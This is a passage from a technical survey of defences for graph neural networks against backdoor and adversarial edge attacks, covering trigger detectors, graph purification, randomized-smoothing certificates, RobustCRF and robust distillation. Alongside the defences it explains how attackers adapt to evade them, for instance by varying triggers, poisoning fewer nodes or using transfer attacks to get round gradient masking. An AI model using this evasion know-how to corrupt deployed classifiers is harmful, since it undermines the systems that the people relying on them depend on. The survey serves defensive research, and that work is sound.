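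Yang, Lai and colleagues also derive certificates, proofs that no trigger up to a given size can change the vote. Suppose each sample draws three of 16 nodes with replacement and the trigger occupies two existing nodes. The trigger is absent from (14/16)³, or 67%, of possible samples, so it can change at most 33% of the votes, and a lead of more than 66 percentage points is safe. The accepted manuscript's condition for existing nodes would certify the prediction even if the top two classes were nearly tied. It seems to be missing a 1 that is in the paper's condition for injected nodes, so a deployer should recheck the proof before relying on it. With 1,000 samples per graph, certified accuracy was only 36.0% on AIDS and 24.1% on NCI1, another molecule dataset.

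#### Single nodes

In node classification, the attacker attaches a trigger of a few nodes to each victim. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Trapping Attacker in Dilemma*, argue that the trigger must outweigh the evidence from the victim's genuine neighbours, either with many nodes that work together or with a few very influential ones. Their method, PRAETORIAN, searches the training graph for both.

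PRAETORIAN looks for nodes that work together by hiding a node's features and trying to reconstruct them from the rest of the graph, because nodes in a repeated trigger pattern are unusually easy to reconstruct. It looks for influential nodes by hiding a node's features and measuring how much the predictions for its neighbours change. On OGB-arxiv, a large citation network, the reconstruction test alone found none of the trigger nodes from the GTA attack, and the influence test alone found none from DPGBA, an attack that imitates normal nodes. The combined method found 89% of the trigger nodes from GTA and 87% of those from DPGBA.

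Across four attacks and four datasets, PRAETORIAN reduced the average attack success rate from 85.0% to 0.55%. But this reduction required training a new model to unlearn the link between the triggers and the attacker's label. When Yang, Tang and colleagues only removed the detected nodes and retrained normally, the success rate was still 66%.

*Boosting Graph Robustness Against Backdoor Attacks* (2025) offers one explanation for why cleaning the training data isn't enough. A trigger that imitates the usual neighbours of the target class can act as an ordinary evasion attack, changing the prediction of a model trained only on clean nodes. The defence therefore also removes triggers from new graphs at prediction time. It finds them with a separately trained detector, because repeating the training-time analysis on the whole graph would take too much computation. The detector relies on triggers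 being unusually similar, so an attacker could try to evade it by varying them.

Yang, Tang and colleagues also tested attackers who adapt to PRAETORIAN. One added random noise to the triggers and poisoned more nodes. This attack could still reach an 80% success rate after the defence, but only with at least 80 victims or a large trigger. Clean accuracy then fell by 10% or more, which a deployer might notice. A less conspicuous attacker used a one-node trigger and only victims already in the target class, so their labels looked correct. With ten victims in Cora, PRAETORIAN found 26% of the trigger nodes, and the attack success rate after the defence was 18.1%. With 40 victims, it found 60% and the success rate fell to 0.4%, so this attacker does better by poisoning fewer nodes.

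Some triggers add no nodes or edges. SPEAR, a recent attack, hides its trigger in the victim's own features. Pan and Chen (2026), in *Universal Graph Backdoor Defense*, tested it against RIGBD, an earlier defence that deletes edges at random and looks for nodes whose predictions change sharply. SPEAR's success rate stayed above 60% on every dataset and exceeded 89% on most, because deleting edges doesn't remove a trigger in the features.

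Pan and Chen instead compare a node's features with the combined features of its neighbours. On OGB-arxiv, the average cosine similarity was 0.81 for clean nodes and 0.09 for nodes attacked by SPEAR. On Flickr, a network of images, the averages were 0.32 and 0.31, so similarity alone would barely separate the two groups. Their full method, CoGBD, trains a model to reconstruct a node's features from its neighbourhood and treats nodes with large errors as suspicious. PRAETORIAN's reconstruction test treats small errors as suspicious, so a deployer can't combine the two scores without first checking whether large or small errors indicate an attack on their own graph.

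The two 2026 papers also disagree about how well RIGBD works. Pan and Chen report that it kept the success rate of attacks that add subgraphs below 15% on all their datasets. Yang, Tang and colleagues measured an average success rate of 55% across such attacks, and 93% for one of them on Cora. Different attack settings or different tuning of RIGBD might explain the gap. Anyone choosing a backdoor detector should therefore test it on their own graph, using triggers of several sizes and at least one that changes only features.

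## Repairing the graph or smoothing the predictions of a fixed model

A detector requires the deployer to set a threshold and handle alarms. Some defences avoid both by processing every input in the same way, attacked or not, before returning the fixed model's prediction. This lowers accuracy or adds computation on clean inputs too.

### GPR-GAE: lowering the weight of suspicious edges

In *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks*, Lee and Park (2025) train a separate model, GPR-GAE, that gives each edge a weight between 0 and 1, whereas the edge detectors described earlier either keep an edge or delete it. The classifier runs on the resulting weighted graph. GPR-GAE learns without class labels or the classifier's outputs, so a deployer can use it with different classifiers.

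GPR-GAE is a graph auto-encoder, a model that turns each node into a vector and then predicts from these vectors which edges belong in the graph. An ordinary GCN would be a poor encoder for this purpose. Message passing makes two nodes more alike as soon as an attacker links them, so the fake edge starts to look plausible. GPR-GAE uses generalized PageRank filters instead:

$$H_k = \sum_{m=0}^{k} \gamma_{k,m}\,\bar{A}^m X W$$

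$X$ is the feature matrix, $W$ is a learned matrix, and $\bar{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix without self-connections. The $m$-th power of $\bar{A}$ collects information from nodes $m$ steps away. The learned coefficients $\gamma_{k,m}$ weight each distance and can be negative.

Suppose a node has the value 1 and its neighbours average −1 because of an attack. A filter with coefficients (0.5, 0.5) gives 0, which hides the conflict. A filter with coefficients (1, −1) gives 2 for this node and 0 for a node whose neighbours also average 1, so its output separates the two cases. GPR-GAE has eight filters, which reach from zero to seven steps. It joins their outputs into one vector per node, and a small network scores each edge from the vectors of the two nodes it connects.

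#### Training on random damage

Lee and Park train the purifier to undo random damage to a clean graph. They add 1.5 fake edges for every genuine one, hide 20% of all edges, and give the rest random weights. The training is self-supervised because the added edges are already known. Unlike GOOD-AT's training, it doesn't simulate attacks on a particular classifier.

Anyone who reimplements the method should check the loss function against the published code. The printed formula rewards correct scores, but its gradient is weakest for the edges with the worst scores, where the gradient of standard cross-entropy is strongest.

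#### Repairing in several steps

At prediction time, GPR-GAE scores the edges, updates their weights, and repeats the process on the updated graph:

$$A^{(t+1)} = A^{(t)} + \alpha\big(\hat{A}^{(t)} - A^{(t)}\big)$$

$A^{(t)}$ holds the current weights, $\hat{A}^{(t)}$ holds the new scores, and $\alpha$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.5$, an edge that starts at weight 1 with a score of 0.2 drops to 0.6, then to 0.4 if its score stays the same. Each correction makes later scores more reliable, because a fake edge with less weight distorts its surroundings less. Lee and Park use $\alpha = 1$, which replaces the weights with the scores at each step, and stop after at most five steps.

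They prove that the process settles if the purifier always brings two different versions of a graph closer together. To check this condition, they added random edges to each test graph and compared 100 pairs of damaged versions. One step shrank the difference to at most 28% to 46% of its original size, depending on the dataset. On Cora it was at most 40%, so five steps would leave at most about 1% of the difference. If that held for real attacks, the classifier would receive almost the same graph with or without an attack. Attacks have much larger effects in the results below, so the condition probably fails for carefully chosen edges. The proof also doesn't guarantee that the process settles on the clean graph.

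#### Results when the attacker knows the purifier

GPR-GAE outputs fractional weights, so an attacker can compute gradients through the purifier and the classifier together. Lee and Park ran PR-BCD this way, along with LR-BCD, a version that also limits the changes around each node. The table gives accuracy on Cora, in per cent, for test nodes that were absent from the training graph. The strongest competitor was an adversarially trained GPRGNN, a classifier built on one generalized PageRank filter.

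| Model | Clean | PR-BCD, 10% | PR-BCD, 25% | PR-BCD, 50% | LR-BCD, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 79.4 | 60.1 | 46.9 | 29.3 | 40.5 |
| Soft-Median | 77.4 | 67.3 | 60.0 | 48.2 | 59.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarially trained | 79.5 | 68.0 | 61.1 | 48.5 | 62.8 |
| GCN with GPR-GAE | 79.4 | 75.6 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 72.5 |

The purifier did not reduce this GCN's clean accuracy, and it more than doubled its accuracy under the heaviest attack. The attack budgets are smaller than they look because each is a percentage of half the total degree of the test nodes. The test set contains a tenth of Cora's nodes, so a 50% budget is about 264 edges, which is 5% of the graph's edges or roughly one per test node.

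Lee and Park tuned the attack by trying eight loss functions and three settings for the number of candidate edges, then used the loss that harmed GPR-GAE most. But both attacks follow gradients, and repair steps that shrink differences between graphs can also shrink the gradients, so an attack that searches without gradients would be a useful further check.

GPR-GAE also outperformed adversarial training in the same comparison on Citeseer, Cora-ML, Pubmed and Chameleon, with all four classifiers tested. In Chameleon, only 23% of edges join nodes of the same class. The Jaccard rule is poorly suited to such graphs, whereas GPR-GAE learns each graph's own pattern.

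To compare with older purifiers, Lee and Park attacked an undefended GCN and reused the attacked graph for every defence. At 50% on Citeseer, accuracy was 25.3% with no defence, 40.6% with the Jaccard rule, 56.6% with GOOD-AT and 66.4% with GPR-GAE. The attack was not designed against any of these defences, so the ranking could change under adaptive attacks.

Results on a large graph are much weaker. On OGB-arXiv, which has 169,343 nodes, GPR-GAE had 42.3% accuracy under the same kind of attack, compared with 33.1% for the undefended GCN. Clean accuracy fell from 70.8% to 69.1%. Lee and Park couldn't run the adaptive attack on this graph because it needed too much memory. They suggest this could count as an advantage, but an attacker with more memory wouldn't face the same limit.

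#### What it needs

Computation grows in proportion to the number of edges, and each prediction takes up to five passes through the purifier and one through the classifier. Lee and Park note that a graphics card with 24 GB of memory is enough for OGB-arXiv if the purifier processes the edges in batches.

The deployer also needs a clean graph for training and a classifier that accepts fractional edge weights. If a vendor's model accepts only whole edges, the weights have to be rounded to 0 or 1. In a test on Citeseer, a one-step version with rounding had slightly better clean accuracy than the full method but lost more accuracy under attack.

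Like the edge detectors, GPR-GAE appears to score only existing edges, so it can't restore missing ones. Lee and Park did not test attacks on node features. The filters start from these features, so an attacker who changes the features could mislead both the purifier and the classifier.

### Randomized smoothing: voting over edited copies

GPR-GAE's robustness is an experimental finding, and a stronger attack could overturn it. Randomized smoothing can prove that no attack within a stated budget changes a given prediction. Its prediction is a majority vote over many randomly edited copies of the graph:

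$$g(G) = \arg\max_{y}\;\Pr\big(f(\phi(G)) = y\big)$$

Here $f$ is the original classifier and $\phi$ is the random editing. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) developed the version that much of the later work on graphs builds on. This version needs only the class that $f$ returns for each copy, so it works with any GNN, including one available only through a vendor's interface.

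#### From a vote to a certificate

Suppose the random editing deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and adds none. On the clean graph, class A wins 90% of the votes. An attacker then adds one edge.

The random editing deletes the attacker's edge in 80% of the copies. Those copies follow the same distribution as copies of the clean graph, so 90% of them still vote for A. Even if every other copy votes against A, A keeps at least 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the votes and still wins. This proof is called a certificate, and it holds whichever edge the attacker chose and however the GNN works inside.

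With two added edges, both disappear in 64% of the copies, and A keeps at least 57.6% of the votes. With three, the guaranteed share falls to 46.1%, which is below half, so the proof no longer works. The certified budget for this node is therefore two added edges. An attack with three might still fail, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

Deleted edges are easier to handle. If the attacker deletes one edge, the attacked copies follow the same distribution as the 80% of clean copies in which the random editing deleted that edge anyway. In the worst case, all the votes against A come from those copies. They then make up 0.1/0.8, or 12.5%, of the votes on the attacked graph, which leaves A with 87.5%. If $p$ is A's share of the clean votes, $p_-$ is the probability of deleting an edge and $r$ is the number of changes, the guaranteed shares are

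$$\text{added edges: } p\,p_-^{\,r} \qquad\qquad \text{deleted edges: } 1 - \frac{1-p}{p_-^{\,r}}$$

The second share stays above one half up to seven deletions. The same vote therefore certifies seven deleted edges but only two added ones.

*EvA* (2025), a paper on evolutionary attacks, gives the general rule that the certified budget covers every change for which the winning class's guaranteed share of the votes stays above 0.5. To find that share for other kinds of random editing, Bojchevski and colleagues group the possible copies by how much more likely each is to come from the clean graph than from the attacked one, then assume the worst possible distribution of votes across the groups. For $r_a$ added and $r_d$ deleted edges, there are $r_a + r_d + 1$ groups, however large the graph is. Earlier methods could need a number of groups that grew with the fourth power of the number of nodes.

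#### How many copies the proof needs

Nobody can classify every possible copy, so the deployer estimates the winning class's share from a sample and uses a lower bound on it. The certificate then holds with a chosen confidence instead of with certainty. Bojchevski and colleagues used a million copies and 99% confidence in their graph experiments.

Larger budgets need more copies. By the formula above, certifying 20 deletions with $p_- = 0.8$ requires A to win more than 99.4% of the votes. To establish this at 99.9% confidence, a deployer needs about 1,200 copies, even if all of them vote for A. The 100-copy vote in the earlier example could improve a prediction, but it couldn't certify 20 deletions.

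#### Certifying a graph that may already be attacked

The example starts from a clean graph, but a deployed model often receives a graph that an attacker may have already edited. If the winner on the received graph remains the winner after any seven edge deletions, it is also the winner on the original graph, provided the attacker added at most seven edges and removed none. A deployer who worries about added edges therefore needs a certificate for deletions from the received graph, which is easier to obtain than one for additions.

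The guarantee covers only whether the smoothed model's prediction changes, so a prediction that is wrong on the original graph can also be certified. Papers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of nodes whose predictions are both correct and certified.

#### Why edges and gaps need different rates

Random editing could simply flip every pair of nodes, linked or not, with the same probability. In Cora-ML, a probability of 1% would give each node about 28 random new neighbours, compared with about six genuine ones on average. But it would delete only 1% of the genuine edges, far too few to hide an attacker's edge.

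Bojchevski and colleagues therefore use two probabilities, $p_-$ for deleting an existing edge and $p_+$ for adding a missing one. They also tested this on node features, such as the words in an abstract. With a single rate of 0.1, the certificate covered an average of about two added or two removed words per node. With $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.01$, it covered an average of 3.4 added or 10.0 removed words. They found changes to edges harder to certify than changes to features. Added edges were the hardest, because a typical node has few neighbours and a handful of new ones can outweigh them.

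Random additions help with this case. Suppose $p_-$ is 0.6, A wins 90% of the clean votes and the attacker adds one edge. With no random additions, A is guaranteed only 0.6 × 0.9, or 54%, of the votes on the attacked graph. With $p_+ = 0.2$, the attacker's edge appears by chance in 20% of the clean copies, and it appears in 40% of the attacked copies. In the worst case, all the clean votes against A come from copies with that edge, so half of those copies vote against A. On the attacked graph, half of the 40% of copies with the edge then vote against A, and A keeps 80% of the votes.

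This assumes that A still wins 90% of the votes after so many random additions. On Cora-ML, a copy made at these rates has about 790,000 random edges and 3,200 genuine ones. *AuditVotes* (Lai, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports 14.0% accuracy for plain smoothing at this setting, which is no better than guessing among seven classes.

#### Cleaning the copies before they vote

AuditVotes tries to recover the lost accuracy by repairing each copy before the GNN classifies it. The most successful of its three repair methods, SimAug, learns a similarity measure from the features of linked and unlinked nodes. It then removes edges between dissimilar nodes and adds edges between very similar ones. The certificate still holds because the repair step and the GNN together count as one classifier, and the proof applies to any classifier.

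The table gives certified accuracy, in per cent, against 20 changed edges. The edges can be anywhere in the graph, so an attacker could change all 20 at one node. The columns for deletions use $p_- = 0.8$ and no random additions, and those for additions use $p_- = 0.6$ and $p_+ = 0.2$.

| Dataset | 20 deletions, plain | 20 deletions, SimAug | 20 additions, plain | 20 additions, SimAug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
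| Citeseer | 51.7 | 60.8 | 14.7 | 70.9 |
| Cora-ML | 48.8 | 61.4 | 14.0 | 71.2 |
| PubMed | 58.7 | 66.2 | out of memory | 80.0 |

Lai and colleagues report an improvement of more than 400% for added edges on Cora-ML, but they measure it against a model that has stopped working. The gains of 7 to 13 points for deletions are a fairer indication of how much the method helps.

On Citeseer, SimAug's accuracy is 70.9% both with no attack and against 20 added edges. A classifier that uses only node features would also keep its accuracy, against any number of added edges and without any voting. In a noisy Cora-ML copy, fewer than one edge in 200 is genuine, so the repair step has to rebuild most of the graph from those same features. A deployer should check that the smoothed model is more accurate than a features-only classifier before running it on 10,000 copies.

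The computation took about nine minutes for all of Cora-ML with 10,000 copies, and SimAug added less than 20 seconds of training.

#### A problem with filtered votes

AuditVotes can also discard the GNN's low-confidence votes, and it comes with a theorem that any such filter preserves the certificate. The printed condition seems too weak to guarantee this. Suppose that $p_-$ is 0.8, there are no random additions, the filter discards 99% of the clean copies, and the rest all vote for A. The attacker adds an edge that makes the GNN vote confidently for B on every copy that contains it. On the attacked graph, 20% of the copies vote for B and only 0.8% still vote for A. B wins, but A counts as unanimous under the printed condition and is certified.

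This happens because the condition uses each class's share of the remaining votes, regardless of how many copies the filter discarded. Dividing by the total number of copies would avoid the problem, because a discarded vote would then count as an abstention. The table above leaves out the filtered results, which are up to about five points higher.

#### Fixed groups instead of random copies

GNNCert, an earlier method that Lai and colleagues also tried to improve, doesn't use random sampling, so its proof holds with certainty and it gives the same answer every time. It uses a hash function to assign each edge to one of a fixed number of groups, and the GNN votes once on each group's graph. Adding or deleting an edge affects only one group, so it can change only one vote. With 20 groups and a vote of 18 to 2 for A, seven edge changes would leave A ahead by at least 11 to 9, but eight could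 produce a tie.

On Cora-ML with 20 groups, GNNCert had a clean accuracy of 68.3% and a certified accuracy of 65.1% against seven changed edges. With SimAug, these rose to 77.0% and 74.2%.

The approach also works on very large graphs. Lai and colleagues tested AGNNCert, an extension of GNNCert, with 100 groups on Amazon2M, a network of 2.4 million products. Clean accuracy was 84.2%, certified accuracy against 30 changed edges was 83.0%, and testing took about two and a half minutes. In each group's graph, a product has about half a neighbour on average, so here too the votes must depend largely on features.

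#### Using smoothing on a model that stays fixed

The certificate is valid for any classifier, but the accuracy figures may not hold for one trained only on clean graphs. Bojchevski and colleagues trained their classifiers on randomly edited graphs to prepare them for the edited copies used at prediction time. A model never trained on graphs missing 80% of their edges may give inconsistent predictions across the copies, which lowers both accuracy and certified budgets. A deployer who can't retrain the model should first try several deletion rates on clean data, and may have to accept a lower rate.

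### RobustCRF: pulling a prediction towards those for similar graphs

Plain smoothing ignores the model's prediction on the original graph and uses only the copies. Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues (2024), in *Post-hoc Robustness Enhancement in Graph Neural Networks with Conditional Random Fields*, argue that this can greatly reduce clean accuracy. Their method, RobustCRF, keeps part of the original prediction. It needs no training and no access to the model's weights.

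The method assumes that similar inputs should get similar predictions. A conditional random field (CRF) is a way to express such preferences as a probability distribution over linked variables. In RobustCRF, each variable is the revised prediction for one possible input graph, and a link joins any two graphs that differ by at most a set amount. For graph $a$, with original prediction $Y_a$, the best revised prediction $\tilde{Y}_a$ is the one that minimises

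$$\sigma\,\|\tilde{Y}_a - Y_a\|^2 + (1-\sigma)\sum_{b} g_{ab}\,\|\tilde{Y}_a - \tilde{Y}_b\|^2$$

The first term penalises moving away from the original prediction. The second penalises disagreement with each similar graph $b$, weighted by its similarity $g_{ab}$. The number $\sigma$, between 0 and 1, sets the relative weight of the two terms.

There are far too many similar graphs to include, and each revised prediction depends on others. Abbahaddou and colleagues therefore sample $L$ similar graphs and treat their predictions as fixed while updating $\tilde{Y}_a$. Setting the derivative to zero gives

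$$\tilde{Y}_a^{\,k+1} = \frac{\sigma Y_a + (1-\sigma)\sum_{b} g_{ab}\,\tilde{Y}_b^{\,k}}{\sigma + (1-\sigma)\sum_{b} g_{ab}}$$

This is a weighted average of the original prediction and the current predictions for the sampled graphs. The paper's formula for the intermediate distribution is missing a minus sign, but the update rule is correct.

Take $\sigma = 0.5$, an original prediction of (0.4, 0.6) and two sampled graphs of weight 1 with predictions (0.7, 0.3) and (0.8, 0.2). The new probability of the first class is

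$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4 + 0.5 \times (0.7 + 0.8)}{0.5 + 0.5 \times 2} = \frac{0.95}{1.5} \approx 0.63$$

The revised prediction is (0.63, 0.37), so the class changes from the second to the first. With $\sigma = 0.9$ it would be (0.46, 0.54), and the class would not change. With $\sigma = 0$, equal weights and a single update, the rule reduces to averaging over random copies, much as in plain smoothing. However, RobustCRF provides no certificate.

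#### The cost of repeated updates

A second update needs revised predictions for the $L$ sampled graphs, and revising each prediction requires another $L$ sampled graphs. With $K$ updates, the method calls the model about $L^K$ times. Abbahaddou and colleagues used five samples and two updates, or about 25 calls. This took 16.4 seconds on average, compared with 0.3 seconds with no updates and 2.0 seconds with one. With 20 samples and two updates, it took 225 seconds.

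#### What the DICE results support

For attacks on edges, Abbahaddou and colleagues used DICE with a budget of 10% of the edges. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation over repeated runs in brackets.

| Dataset | GCN, clean | RobustCRF, clean | GCN, DICE | RobustCRF, DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 83.42 (1.00) | 83.52 (0.04) | 81.87 (0.73) | 82.44 (0.41) |
| CoraML | 85.60 (0.40) | 85.69 (0.09) | 83.34 (0.60) | 84.71 (0.32) |
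| CiteSeer | 70.66 (1.18) | 72.16 (0.30) | 71.76 (1.06) | 71.48 (0.15) |
| PolBlogs | 95.16 (0.64) | 95.40 (0.24) | 87.14 (0.86) | 90.46 (0.25) |

On Cora, RobustCRF gains 0.57 points. With ten independent runs per model, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.27 points, so the gain is borderline. The loss of 0.28 points on CiteSeer is within the variation between runs. The undefended GCN is also more accurate on CiteSeer under DICE than on the clean graph, so the attack did no measurable harm there. Only the gains of 1.4 points on CoraML and 3.3 points on PolBlogs are clearly larger than the variation between runs. GOOD-AT did slightly better than RobustCRF on PolBlogs, with 90.93%.

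The standard deviations are puzzling. RobustCRF adjusts the outputs of a trained GCN, so its accuracy should vary between training runs about as much as the GCN's does. On the clean Cora graph, the GCN's standard deviation is 1.00 points and RobustCRF's is 0.04, which is less than the change in accuracy from misclassifying one more test node. The RobustCRF runs may have all used the same trained model, in which case part of each difference in accuracy could come from which model the experimenters trained.

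DICE, the weakest attack in the earlier comparison, lowered the GCN's accuracy on Cora by only 1.55 points, so no defence could have gained much more than that by undoing it. The results support the claim that RobustCRF lowers clean accuracy only slightly, and they suggest that it helps against crudely chosen edits on some graphs. They do not show how it performs against an attacker who selects the most harmful edges, let alone one who averages over the same kind of copies while searching for them.

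The tests on features used a stronger attack, a version of PGD, and the gains were smaller. Accuracy rose from 76.38% to 76.41% on Cora and from 67.57% to 67.90% on CiteSeer, but fell from 50.24% to 50.10% on OGB-arXiv.

#### Why the copies rarely remove the attack

The sampling method may explain why RobustCRF gains so little against changed edges. It flips random pairs of nodes, with no separate rate for existing edges. With the published settings for Cora, a sampled copy of the graph has about 52 flipped pairs out of 3.7 million. Nearly all of these pairs were unlinked, so the copy gains about 52 random edges and keeps almost every original one. The chance that a copy deletes a particular adversarial edge is roughly 1 in 70,000.

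The sampled graphs therefore nearly always contain the whole attack, and the predictions on them tend to repeat the error. In the worked example, the predictions on the two sampled graphs differed from the original, which would be unusual under this scheme. One remedy could be to delete existing edges at a much higher rate, as Bojchevski and colleagues did for smoothing. Many copies would then lose the attacker's edge, and the average would include correct predictions. A deployer using RobustCRF against added edges should try this change first and measure its effect on clean accuracy.

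## Distilling a robust GNN student

Randomized smoothing and RobustCRF run the deployed model many times for every prediction. Distillation moves the extra computation into training. The deployer trains a student once on the deployed model's outputs, and the student makes each prediction in a single pass. But most distillation research aims at smaller or more accurate models, and learning from soft labels doesn't by itself make a student harder to attack.

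### The distillation loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one number per class, called a logit, and a softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Distillation first divides the logits by a temperature $\tau$:

$$p_i^{\tau} = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$. At $\tau = 1$ this is the ordinary softmax, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. For example, the logits (4, 2, 0) give (0.87, 0.12, 0.02) at temperature 1 and (0.51, 0.31, 0.19) at temperature 4. The probabilities at temperature 4 show more clearly that the second class is a closer alternative than the third, and a plain label doesn't include this information.

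Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based Knowledge Distillation*, a survey of more than 100 papers, give the standard loss as a sum of two terms:

$$L = \mathrm{CE}(y,\, p_S) + \alpha\,\tau^2\, D_{KL}\big(p_T^{\tau}\,\|\,p_S^{\tau}\big)$$

CE is the cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the student gives the true label $y$. $p_S$ is the student's prediction at temperature 1, while $p_S^{\tau}$ and $p_T^{\tau}$ are the student's and teacher's predictions at temperature $\tau$. $D_{KL}$ is the KL divergence, which the first node detectors also used, and $\alpha$ sets the teacher's influence. Raising the temperature shrinks the gradient of the second term by a factor of roughly $\tau^2$, so the loss multiplies that term by $\tau^2$ to keep the teacher's influence from weakening.

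In node classification, the first term covers only labelled nodes, but the second can cover every node the teacher makes a prediction for. In Kipf and Welling's version of Cora, the first term uses 140 true labels and the second can use up to 2,708 soft labels.

### Defensive distillation and why it failed

According to *Adversarially Robust Distillation* (Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues, 2019), Papernot and colleagues introduced "defensive distillation" in 2016 to protect image classifiers. The teacher and student have the same architecture. The teacher trains on the true labels, while the student trains on the teacher's soft labels at a high temperature and then makes predictions at temperature 1. The student resisted one type of attack that changes a limited number of pixels.

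The return to temperature 1 explains much of this apparent success. To reproduce a soft label of (0.88, 0.12) at temperature 20, the student needs logits of about 40 and 0. At temperature 1, the same logits give the second class a probability of about $4 \times 10^{-18}$. The derivative of the first probability with respect to its own logit falls from about 0.005 at temperature 20 to about $4 \times 10^{-18}$ at temperature 1. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic may round that to zero, which leaves a gradient-based attack with no direction to follow.

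But the student's decision boundary lies where the two logits are equal, and dividing both by the same number doesn't move it. Suppose this student is a GNN and each adversarial edge reduces the gap between the logits by 15:

| Edges added | Gap between logits | Probability of the wrong class, temperature 1 | Same, temperature 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0.000000000000000004 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.00000000001 | 0.22 |
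| 2 | 10 | 0.00005 | 0.38 |
| 3 | −5 | 0.993 | 0.56 |

The third edge changes the predicted class at either temperature. An attacker who looks only at rounded probabilities at temperature 1 sees no progress from the first two edges and might give up, but the logits show that every edge helps, whether or not they are divided by 20.

This effect is called gradient masking. The defence hides the directions that an attack would follow, but the harmful inputs still exist. Carlini and Wagner broke defensive distillation in 2016 and 2017 with attacks that worked from the logits. The attacks succeeded whether the limit was on the number of pixels changed, the largest change to any pixel or the overall distance from the original image.

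Goldblum and colleagues repeated the check on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes. An ordinary teacher classified 94.75% of clean images correctly, but none of the images attacked with 20-step PGD. Two students distilled from it at temperature 30 classified at least 93.5% of clean images correctly, and also none of the attacked ones.

### Smoothing distillation for GCNs

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Can Adversarial Network Attack be Defended?*, brought the idea to graphs under the name smoothing distillation. They train a GCN at temperature $T$, record its soft labels for the training nodes, and train a second GCN of the same architecture on both the soft and the true labels. The second GCN runs at temperature 1 after training. The combined loss is

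$$L_{\text{all}} = \frac{1}{T^2+1}\,L_{\text{soft}} + \frac{T^2}{T^2+1}\,L_{\text{true}}$$

With $T = 10$, the value used in the experiments, the soft labels get a weight of 1/101 and the true labels get 100/101. The standard loss instead multiplies the soft-label term by $\tau^2$, so the printed formula may have the two weights swapped. If the formula is correct, the student learns very little from its teacher.

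In the experiments, the attacker could change one link per target. The two attacks were Nettack and the fast gradient attack (FGA), which flips the link that has the largest gradient at the target. Without a defence, FGA succeeded on 66% of targets and Nettack on 49%, averaged over three datasets. The table shows the percentage by which each defence reduced each attack's success rate.

| Dataset and attack | Smoothing distillation | Smoothed labels, no teacher | Adversarial training |
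|---|---|---|---|
| Polblogs, FGA | 20.7 | 25.4 | 24.9 |
| Polblogs, Nettack | 17.4 | 28.9 | 24.2 |
| Cora, FGA | 12.4 | 31.1 | 28.6 |
| Cora, Nettack | 18.6 | 20.5 | 21.8 |
| Citeseer, FGA | 6.8 | 31.7 | 31.2 |
| Citeseer, Nettack | 4.3 | 5.7 | 5.3 |

These are relative reductions, so lowering a success rate of 66% by 12.4% leaves it at 58%. Smoothing distillation was the weakest of the three defences in every row. The method in the middle column has no teacher and gives every wrong class a small target value during training. The distilled GCN's clean accuracy was also poor on Cora and Citeseer, which Chen and colleagues attribute to a small negative effect of distillation.

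The objection to defensive distillation applies here as well, and the paper provides evidence for it. Chen and colleagues name gradient masking as a goal, because it makes attacks harder to construct from the model's gradients. They also used GCNs with and without the defence to generate attacked graphs, then ran other methods on those graphs. One was Louvain, which has no trained weights and finds communities from the links alone. When the distilled GCN generated the graphs, FGA's success rate against Louvain was 30% lower on a network of 105 books and 56% lower on a network of 62 dolphins.

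The attacks did less damage to Louvain because FGA chose worse links when it followed the distilled model's gradients. Distilling a GCN can't have made Louvain itself more robust. Worse link choices probably explain some of the reduction in the main table too, since those attacks also used the trained GCN to choose links.

An attacker can get around this by training an ordinary GNN and using its gradients to choose the links. *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks* (2024) tested such transfer attacks between architectures and found that attacks built on other models easily affected a GCN. An attacker who can change only one link may not need gradients. A node in Cora has 2,707 possible links to add or remove, so an attacker who can query the model can try them all.

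### Training the student on attacked inputs

Goldblum and colleagues' own method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), changes what the student sees during training. For each training image, ARD searches for a small change that makes the current student err. The student then has to give the attacked image the same prediction that the teacher gives the clean one:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\alpha\,t^2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(S_\theta^t(X+\delta),\, T^t(X)\big) + (1-\alpha)\,\ell\big(S_\theta^t(X),\, y\big)\Big]$$

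Here $S_\theta$ is the student with weights $\theta$, $T$ is the teacher, $t$ is the temperature and $\ell$ is the cross-entropy. The change within the permitted size that most increases the student's cross-entropy is $\delta$, which PGD approximates. Because the student changes during training, ARD needs new attacks at every step. The teacher's predictions are for clean images, so they can be computed once and stored.

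The student in the table is MobileNetV2, a small network designed for phones. The teacher is ResNet18, which has about five times as many parameters. All figures are percentage accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| How the student was trained | Clean | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary distillation, ordinary teacher | 93.5 | 0.0 |
| Ordinary distillation, adversarially trained teacher | 76.9 | 38.2 |
| ARD, ordinary teacher | 84.2 | 44.6 |
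| ARD, adversarially trained teacher | 79.5 | 50.2 |
| Adversarial training, no teacher | 80.5 | 46.9 |

The adversarially trained teacher itself scored 76.5% on clean images and 44.5% under PGD, so its ARD student was better on both.

The third row is the most relevant to someone whose deployed model is fragile. With an ordinary teacher, training the student on attacked inputs instead of clean ones raised its robust accuracy from 0% to 44.6%. This was slightly below the robust accuracy of adversarial training without a teacher, but clean accuracy was almost four points higher. A fragile GNN might therefore be a useful teacher if the student trains on attacked graphs.

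ARD also held up better than defensive distillation when the attack used more computation. A student distilled from a larger teacher had 50.4% accuracy under PGD with 20 steps and 50.0% with 1,000 steps. This result doesn't rule out gradient masking, which can survive a longer search that follows the same gradients. *On the benefits of knowledge distillation for adversarial robustness* (Maroto, Ortiz-Jiménez and Frossard, 2022) tested a related method with AutoAttack, a set of attacks that includes one that doesn't use gradients. Distillation raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.2% to 61.2% when the teacher and student were both adversarially trained WideResNet-28 networks.

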